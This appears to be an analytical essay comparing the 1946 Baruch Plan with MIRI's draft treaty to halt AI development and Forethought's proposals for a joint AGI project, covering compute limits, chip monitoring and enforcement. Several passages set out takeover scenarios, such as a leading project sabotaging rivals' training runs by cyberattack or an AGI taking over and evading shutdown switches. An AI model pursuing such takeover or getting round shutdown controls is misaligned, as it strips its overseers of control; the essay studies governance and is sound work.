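Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply.

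In December 1946 ten members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An atomic authority without the Soviet Union would have made little sense, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. They are probably right, but some of these causes matter more for AI than others.

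Mistrust is the most obvious reason the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an international atomic authority. They were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 reduced American support for any deal. A Soviet adviser predicted that the authority would really be an American one, a reasonable fear when the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Yet the two countries later signed treaties limiting their missiles without trusting each other much more. Mistrust made an agreement harder, but a well-designed plan might have worked despite it.

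The order of the steps made this a bad design. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan required the Soviets to show both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Gromyko's plan was no fairer, since it required the Americans to disarm before they had any assurance about Soviet activity. Because only the United States had bombs, neither side could offer a like-for-like exchange. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal strength in nuclear and conventional forces might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

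Secrecy did damage within the American government by giving great influence to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, although two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that others might catch up in four. Few people could challenge Groves's estimate because it rested partly on secret efforts to buy up the world's uranium. Officials who believed him thought they could let the talks fail and still keep the American monopoly for a long time.

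Secrecy created a dilemma for the two governments that better officials could not have removed, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet atomic plants. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-control campaign group ControlAI, rightly concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty, but it describes the power they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. In 1946 that power was substantial, because keeping the plants' locations secret helped protect them from American bombers.

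The remaining explanation is that neither side meant what it proposed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* treats the American offer as an early and serious attempt at control. Oppenheimer's group does seem to have believed in its plan. But Baruch preferred no deal to any further concession, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was continuing the talks mainly for propaganda. On the Soviet side, Stalin committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

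If Gromyko was right, Stalin's decision was enough to defeat any plan, and a fairer sequence would have made no difference while he lived. But there is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and this is a single case. Sequence and secrecy are more useful causes to study because they would have caused trouble even between two sincere governments, and they could do so again over AI.

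The episode also gives supporters of AI agreements some encouragement, because it shows that political will can form quickly. In about two years, a few physicists' proposal for an international body to take over a whole industry, including the world's most powerful weapon, became official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists. However, the political will disappeared just as quickly in 1946.

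### A draft agreement to halt AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development short of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The two countries would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep registers, monitor training and update the technical limits, but either country could veto its actions.

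Nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the computation, or "compute", used in training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Training that uses more than | Rule | Time to reach this level on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
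| 10²³ FLOP, when it modifies an existing model | Banned | About ten weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | About two years |

The H100 is a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a university laboratory might own that many. Countries would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than this and open it to monitoring. This limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because the largest legal undeclared cluster would need about two years to reach the banned level if it ran at half its top speed, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

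These limits would have stopped frontier development immediately. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but developers would need an exemption to train another on that scale, which the Technical Body might grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it would then update every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could destroy them only under supervision. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. This is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia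 designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

The coalition would also have to check what the chips were doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a large new model. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch the chips off.

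Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any country, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to train AI across scattered computers, or improve AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

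If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also watch the other with satellites and other intelligence methods, and the draft forbids them to obstruct this monitoring.

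Action against a state that refused to comply would escalate in stages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists trade restrictions, visa bans, appeals to the Security Council and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes. Members could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. These powers would apply to members and non-members alike, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous wherever someone built it.

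### What its designers think is feasible

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, though they warn that progress in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also expect smaller clusters of chips to be much harder for inspectors to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and the search may become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the legal limit of 16.

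That gap is less damaging than it looks. A secret cluster of 100 chips would need roughly four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and the resulting model would still be far smaller than the largest of 2025. By then, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At today's efficiency, a cheat would need many hidden clusters to get ahead of the frontier, or one large enough to find. The authors expect sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians to expose many of the smaller clusters.

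Existing models are a harder problem. The draft mainly restricts the creation of new AI and leaves old models running, partly because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence. Newer models are considerably more capable, and any agreement would have to deal with the models that existed when it took effect. If those models could do AI research well, inspectors would need to know what millions of users were asking them to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new model. Scher and colleagues say that such monitoring might become much more expensive or even impossible.

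The basic limits have not changed since November 2025. MIRI gave the same figures in its May 2026 summary, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July with the same title and the same claim that the proposal would suffice "if implemented today". But they estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would have roughly halved in the eight months between the two versions, so someone could achieve more within the same limit. The claim may still have been true in July, but with a smaller margin of safety.

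MIRI describes a gradual route to adoption. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI governance to avoid extinction*, similarly proposed that governments first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict AI development, and use it for an international halt later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Governments seem more likely to take gradual steps, but each year spent on them would leave more chips to find and more capable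 models in use.

### Uranium and chips compared

Inspectors in 1946 would have had to find mines, refineries and reactors across the Soviet Union, a closed country. American planners had little idea where these facilities were and badly underestimated the country's uranium supply. Large AI data centres and advanced chip factories are easier to find. But a cluster of AI chips, unlike a stock of uranium, in effect becomes more potent when researchers find a more efficient way to train a model. The coalition would therefore have to inspect researchers' work as well as their equipment, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a uranium refinery.

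AI would also be harder to separate from ordinary life. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and businesses already use it widely. Strict control of AI would affect companies, universities and investors in many countries, while a strict atomic authority would have inconvenienced only a handful of programmes. The draft would, however, let owners keep their chips and most people keep the AI services they already have.

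The American draft of 1946 required the weaker side to reveal its secrets first and let the stronger side give up its weapons last. MIRI's draft is much fairer in this respect, because both powers would declare their chips within the same 120 days and stop large training runs at the same time. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but they estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind.

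China would make a less visible sacrifice. The draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to make them, and any transfer of chipmaking equipment would require American consent in the Council. China's chip industry is growing but still lags behind the foreign suppliers that the most advanced chips depend on. The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, so China could buy chips more easily, but it would lose the right to catch up in making them. A Chinese negotiator might see these restrictions as Wallace saw Baruch's sequence, as a concession that only one side has to make.

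Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a state gains by continuing to build them. A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from thousands more warheads, so at some point it can stop. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a state. This makes a promise to stop harder to keep and creates what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone may still fail because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The temptation would largely disappear if both governments came to believe that superintelligence would kill its makers, so the draft's success depends more on that belief than on any of its clauses.

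Neither plan gives the new authority an army. Under Baruch's plan, the threat of atomic attack would in practice have been an American threat, since nobody else had the weapons. MIRI's draft leaves force to the member states, and the Council reviews what they do. Abecassis, one of the draft's designers, describes the agreement in a later post as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies have made against an urgent common danger. The comparison fits action against a third country, but it fits less well if one of the two leading members cheats.

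Baruch thought abolishing the veto would deal with that case. His critics, including Acheson, replied that the veto didn't matter, because a great power that broke the treaty would face either war or no punishment, whatever the voting rules. They were right, and the same reasoning weakens the criticism of MIRI's consensus rule. If China hid a data centre and blocked an inspection, a majority vote against it would not get inspectors inside. The United States would have to decide what to do on its own, as it would without any Council.

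### Whether either body would be a singleton

Neither would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it would lack secure supremacy or control over the major features of its domain. The Atomic Development Authority would have had no power over taxes, borders or conventional armies. It could not have stopped a major state from seizing the plants on that state's territory, and its designers planned where to put the plants with that possibility in mind. Baruch's penalties would have made the authority more dangerous to defy, but the United States would have held the power to enforce them.

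Bostrom uses "domain" in a much wider sense than atomic energy alone. Even in that narrower sense, the Authority would not have been supreme, because a member could have expelled it by force.

MIRI's Technical Body is even further from a singleton, because two governments could overrule it at any time. The Executive Council comes closer, because the United States and China, if they agreed, could inspect laboratories worldwide, approve or refuse training runs in other countries and attack those who would not stop. But it would be less stable than a singleton, since either member could block the other or leave after 12 months' notice. It would also settle only one problem, leaving the two powers free to compete over Taiwan, trade or nuclear weapons.

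States could therefore, at least in principle, govern one technology strictly without creating a singleton, but the arrangement would bind its founders only while they wished to stay. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from Baruch's failure that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. MIRI's draft partly follows this approach, since its Technical Body would own no chips and build no models, unlike Baruch's Authority or the joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which would have a monopoly on developing AGI.

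An international authority can fall well short of a singleton and still threaten freedom, because governments would track researchers, monitor computing and punish people for pursuing forbidden ideas. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a successful superintelligence project could give between one and ten people control of the most powerful technology. That reply assumes that somebody would control the result, although they also argue that nobody yet knows how to. They argue more convincingly that governments could limit the new powers to a narrow purpose and share them between countries. But an authoritarian government might not respect those limits at home, and foreign inspectors could do little about it.

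### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

The most serious technical difficulty is that the agreement would have to chase a moving target. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that people may own without declaring it must fall by the same factor to give the same protection. After *n* years, the limit would be

16 ÷ 3ⁿ

The limit would fall to a single H100 chip in about two and a half years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers, so the limit would reach ordinary computers roughly one to two years later. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

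They do not want governments to monitor home computers, and doubt that governments could, so they propose restricting the research itself. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work, so intelligence agencies could monitor many of those critical researchers. Most researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A ban on publishing and funding the work would slow it even if some people continued in secret.

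The reply is plausible for large projects, which need many people and chips, but weaker for new ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to AI. The inspectors who check training methods would see only declared runs.

The ban would also have to work extremely well to last for decades. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the limit on undeclared clusters would fall to one chip after about ten and a half years. Delaying that point to about 29 years would require holding the gain to 10% a year. These figures ignore improvements in the chips themselves, which the draft also restricts, and a single 2025 chip might not be dangerous even then. Still, they suggest that the agreement is much better suited to delaying superintelligence for a decade than for a generation. A decade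 might still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which is the purpose of the proposed halt.

### Enforcement and the risk of war

A treaty that authorises attacks on data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article concerns defence against an armed attack, and a state that believed its AI project was safe would not accept that training a model counted as an armed attack. If the state had nuclear weapons, it might retaliate.

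MIRI replies that the danger exists with or without a treaty. Without one, a government that believed a rival was about to build a lethal superintelligence might still attack, and rivals can still threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The draft treaty would at least give governments inspections, a dispute procedure that requires answers within five days, and sanctions to try before force. Clear rules on what is forbidden could also prevent a war started by mistake.

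This argument is persuasive about misunderstandings and states weak enough to coerce, but it does not help much with a determined nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably reduced the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has so far survived those failures, but by MIRI's reasoning it would not survive even one failure to stop superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have to be willing to fight in cases where governments have usually accepted the result.

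The years of the American atomic monopoly show how hard that decision can be. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. The government never issued one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the public was tired of war, officials overestimated their lead, and planners did not know where many of the targets were. The United States also had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and a strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of much of Europe.

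Some of those obstacles would be smaller for AI, since the locations of declared data centres are known. The draft agreement gathers chips into a few places partly so that other countries can disable them quickly, and Scher and colleagues hope that this prospect will deter cheating. But the draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that expelled the inspectors could begin a large training run almost immediately, while sanctions usually take much longer to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories in advance might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but they reject this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to accept in peacetime but leaves less time to avoid a war if a great power breaks it.

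## The first AGI project as a de facto world government

The atomic authority of 1946 and MIRI's coalition could begin only if governments agreed to create them. A single authority might also grow out of the first project to build AGI, without anyone agreeing to it in advance. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave reasons to expect this in a note in January 2026. A companion note defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

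### How the project would come to govern

Whoever builds an AGI has to specify how it should behave, in a document that developers call a constitution or model specification. No such document can cover every case, and somebody must have the power to change it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the board has final authority over the document, it controls the AGI and, by default, any systems the project builds later.

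A large enough intelligence explosion would then turn AGI into superintelligence while other developers were still behind. Unless someone quickly restrained the project, its lead would effectively become a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99% of the economy, rapidly building an army and disarming every other military without bloodshed. The project might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from developing superintelligence, and keep the resources of space for itself. Forethought acknowledges that all this is speculative.

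At that point the project would decide what happened to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. By Bostrom's definition it would be a singleton, even if its board never claimed to govern anyone.

The argument assumes that developers know how to make an AGI obey anybody. If they do not, the board would not control the AGI, and the AGI itself might take over, which the note lists as a separate possibility. The argument also depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project. A fast explosion that soon stalled would leave the project only somewhat ahead, and one that relied on outside chipmakers would give them leverage over the project. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but does not claim to know whether it would have all three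 features.

The note is unfinished work on a subject its publisher does not plan to pursue, and its recommendations are tentative and conditional. The possibility of an unplanned world government makes some ways of running an AGI project more attractive, but other considerations might still count against them. For example, a government might be worse than a company at keeping its AI under control.

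### Why a company is less likely to end up in charge

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to reach this position. The company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger becomes clear. Threatening a takeover might be enough to stop the company.

A government with its own AGI project has no stronger body above it. Other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips to make it share the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with enough computers can copy and run). A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

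A government's greater force would help it against a company only if officials noticed in time what the company had built. It would not help if they needed months to understand the system and the decisive period lasted weeks. According to the note, a government would probably step in, but hastily and without foreign partners. The private project would then become a national one, under rules officials improvised.

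The comparison also raises a problem for the note's own remedy, a multilateral project. Sharing control among several governments would make a dictatorship less likely. But a coalition is harder for outsiders to stop than a single country, so it is more likely to become a world government, and therefore a singleton. Someone who wants to avoid any singleton, however well governed, has a reason to oppose the remedy.

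### When a lead becomes decisive

AI developers measure their leads in weeks or months, but dominance depends on a difference in power. A simple model connects the two. Suppose that every developer's capability doubles at the same regular interval, and that the nearest rival follows the leader's path a fixed time behind. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the rival's, is then

2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

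A project seven weeks ahead of its rival is about 1.3 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every week.

| Gap to the nearest rival | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 128 |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 | about 170,000 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 | about 1.5 billion |

The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's stays the same as long as the doubling time does. It grows when progress speeds up, because the leader reaches the faster period first. Suppose that AI systems become able to improve themselves at some level of capability, and the doubling time then falls from four months to one week. A leader seven weeks ahead is 1.3 times as capable as its rival on reaching that level. By the time the rival gets there seven weeks later, the leader has doubled its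 capability seven times and is 128 times as capable.

This is the core of the case for taking small leads seriously, but it relies on progress staying exponential. Whether it does depends on the returns to self-improvement, or how much faster a more capable system can improve itself. In the model, the speed of improvement rises in proportion to capability. If it rises only with the square root of capability, then capability grows with the square of the time since self-improvement began. A leader that started seven weeks before its rival would then be four times as capable as the rival 14 weeks after starting, but only about 1.2 times as capable after 70 weeks, even if the rival did nothing special to catch up.

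Returns could also increase. If the speed of improvement rises with the square of capability, the growth curve becomes vertical after a finite time. A leader seven weeks ahead of its rival would be twice as capable when it is seven weeks from that point, and eight times as capable when it is one week away. A project might follow this curve for long enough to win, although physical limits would stop it from reaching the end.

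The evidence is indirect and points towards diminishing returns. To reduce a model's errors by the same amount again, developers have to multiply the computation used in training. AI companies have also needed rapidly growing numbers of staff and chips to keep progress steady. This counts against the most dramatic scenarios but doesn't rule them out, because the evidence comes from people improving AI. A system that could learn better ways of thinking without being retrained might improve much faster.

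Physical bottlenecks also limit how much a project can gain from a short lead. If training each new model takes three to six months, a project with a seven-week lead cannot finish one successor before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. Developers can change the software around a model more quickly, but data centres and power stations take months or years to build. A one-week doubling time would therefore have to come almost entirely from better software running on existing chips. The billionfold advantage in the table would require about thirty such doublings in a row, which is a good reason to doubt that the formula holds that far.

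Even a very capable system needs time to turn capability into power. Breaking into a rival's computers and quietly corrupting its training run might take days or weeks, so cyberattack is the most likely method in a close race. Winning political influence takes much longer, since elections are years apart, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would probably also take too long. If a project seven weeks ahead needs a year to build factories for a robot army, its rivals will reach the capability it started with long before the first factory opens. They may still be far behind by then, but if they know enough to defend themselves, the leader will be too late to take control.

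Rivals could also combine. If capability doubled every four months and rivals could simply add theirs together, two rivals who were each seven weeks behind would together be about one and a half times as strong as the leader. If capability doubled every week, the leader could easily defeat both. So whether a seven-week lead allows a balance of power depends on how fast AI is improving.

### How large the leads are

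The best available figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held the position for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). Some of these changes were companies overtaking their own models. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. If the first of these came in February 2024, each laboratory's lead has lasted roughly eleven weeks on average.

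Countries have larger leads than companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University found in its AI Index that the performance gap "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led by only 2.7%. A small difference in test scores can take months to close, so the two findings may be compatible. However, Stanford also says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's index.

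Downloadable open-weight models show how quickly a capability spreads beyond the companies at the frontier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January, up from an October 2025 estimate of three months. An update of 16 October 2026 to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which is probably the most relevant figure here because a project seeking dominance might begin with cyberattacks. The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, based on tests whose questions developers have never seen.

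According to Globaia, AI systems' "autonomous work horizons", the length of the tasks they can do on their own, double every four months. With that figure, the formula gives the leading company an advantage of 1.3 to 1.6 over its nearest rival and the United States an advantage of about 3.4 over China, both far short of world domination.

These numbers are rough proxies, and the gaps are uncertain. The top of the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 8-point deficit of open models represents about seven months of progress rather than four. Part of the reason for the uncertainty is that companies release models weeks or months apart, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Matching a trailing model with the nearest frontier model above or below it will overestimate or underestimate the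 gap. Published scores also exclude any stronger model that a company is using privately.

The formula requires a quantity that doubles, but the index has risen in a straight line, and a model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75. Task length does double, but a system that can work alone for twice as long does not have twice the power. To dominate the world, a project would need energy, factories, secure computers and people willing to cooperate, none of which these tests measure.

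The figures also come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that work and the doubling time falls sharply, today's small leads could matter a lot. Short leads are therefore good evidence against dominance at the present speed of progress, but weak evidence against it during an intelligence explosion.

The average lead understates how much it matters whether a project's rivals are companies or countries. If Washington merged the leading American laboratories into one project, its nearest rival would be about seven months behind instead of seven weeks. With monthly doubling, the longer lead would raise the project's advantage from a factor of 3 to a factor of 128, even if the merger did not speed up research. A government that nationalised AI to prevent a company from taking over would therefore remove the project's closest competitors.

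### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's remedy is for several democracies to control the first AGI project together, so that if it does become a world government, no single leader will be in charge. A simple calculation in the note illustrates the benefit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of any given democracy has authoritarian ambitions. If *n* countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders want to is

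0.2ⁿ

This probability is 20% for one country and 0.16% for four. The second figure is probably too low because it treats the leaders as independent, while allied democracies face the same crises and their politics often move together. The result also depends on how many governments have to cooperate, which the voting rules determine.

The model for those rules is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. Congress passed a law in 1962 to create COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to work with other countries on a satellite system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to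 broadcast the moon landing.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5% from then on. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

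The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and began to move management of the system from COMSAT to Intelsat. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade before competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened it. Its members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence would make Chinese participation more likely. China, other countries and large companies could buy a stake and join later.

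The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, a threshold a thousand times higher than the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training altogether. MIRI wants an international body to prevent superintelligence, while Forethought wants one to build it and stay far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback Forethought accepts in return for more control.

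### Who would have the votes

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

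According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project from real influence over a few decisions. Letting the US government run the project day to day would also make it faster and more acceptable to Americans. This is a sensible compromise, but it weakens the argument that involving more governments makes the project safer, because the US could make ordinary decisions alone.

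The protection on major decisions is also weaker than it looks. Companies could buy equity but not votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the countries' shares counted towards the total, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, just over two-thirds. The United States could then pass the vote-share test alone. Its only remaining restraint would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement. Adding it would be easy, and the project should not start without it.

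Forethought rejects two simpler voting systems. With one vote per country, people in about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. One vote per person would reward whichever country expanded its population fastest, and after AGI a country might do this by creating digital citizens or using artificial wombs and robot carers. Fixed weights prevent a country from taking control through population growth. But Forethought acknowledges that they could leave most people with very little say if populations changed greatly.

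Its reasons for limiting control to democracies are more debatable. One is that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and pressing for one might make Washington go ahead alone. The other is based on the number of people represented. Going from a dictator to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from a coalition of hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten more. This is reasonable if the aim is a variety of moral views, but it will not persuade the billions left out, who have their own interests to protect.

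### Whether the interim would end

Nobody knows how to design a good world government for a world with AGI, so the note recommends a temporary arrangement. Under the draft treaty, members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, they would have more experience and the help of advanced AI.

Intelsat is weak evidence that this would work. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence in exchange for control during the years that mattered most. AGI might make the American lead grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make a similar deal. It might also be less willing to honour one. If capability doubled every four months, 15 doublings in five years would increase it about 33,000 times, and getting a government to share power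 after that is a classic commitment problem.

Forethought's proposal includes physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

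These safeguards would help most before superintelligence exists. Dividing an encrypted file protects a stored model, but a model in use has to run on computers, and half of them would be in the United States. Governments would also have to use the switches before a more capable system found a way around them. If six founders had to approve every important use, they might become less cautious for the sake of convenience after a few uneventful months.

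### Why Washington might agree

The United States could build AGI without most of its allies, so it would need a reason to share control. Allies could share the cost, which Forethought expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They could also contribute researchers and guarantee American developers priority access to advanced chips. If Washington refused to share control, they might withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or threaten to build a rival.

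Allies have more to bargain with over AI than they did over satellites. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a competing satellite system, but they lacked the technology. Today, nobody can yet replace ASML or TSMC. Allies may therefore get better terms, though they may also take longer to agree. Intelsat came together in two years partly because the European states had to accept the best deal they could get.

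The United States dominated satellite technology but shared it through Intelsat because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build or permit ground stations and help allocate radio frequencies. It ordered the first satellite before signing the agreements. Intelsat is evidence that a leading power may choose to share control when sharing serves its aims, but not that allies can make it share when it would rather act alone.

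American leaders' interest in a joint project depends largely on whether they expect an intelligence explosion. If they see AI as another technology like electricity, sharing costs may appeal to them, but they will see little need for unusual safeguards. If they expect an explosion, allies' threats become more believable because those allies face losing all power, but the United States would also gain much more by going alone. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as another technology. The government may therefore take up a joint project only when little time is left, which is a good reason to work out the details beforehand.

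### CERN, a global monopoly and private development

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common model for joint AI research. Its member states share the costs, each has one vote on its council, and it publishes its results openly. This works well for particle physics because nobody can use the results to conquer another country. Publishing a powerful AI model would give it to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse it. Forethought's main objection to the CERN model is that people will probably use AGI more for commerce than for science. It makes the same objection to using the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model.

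A CERN-style laboratory could still study how to make AI safe, since publishing its results would help every developer. But companies and governments could keep building their own systems, so the laboratory would not settle who controlled AGI. To prevent a rival from becoming a world government, the consortium would also need a monopoly on AGI development.

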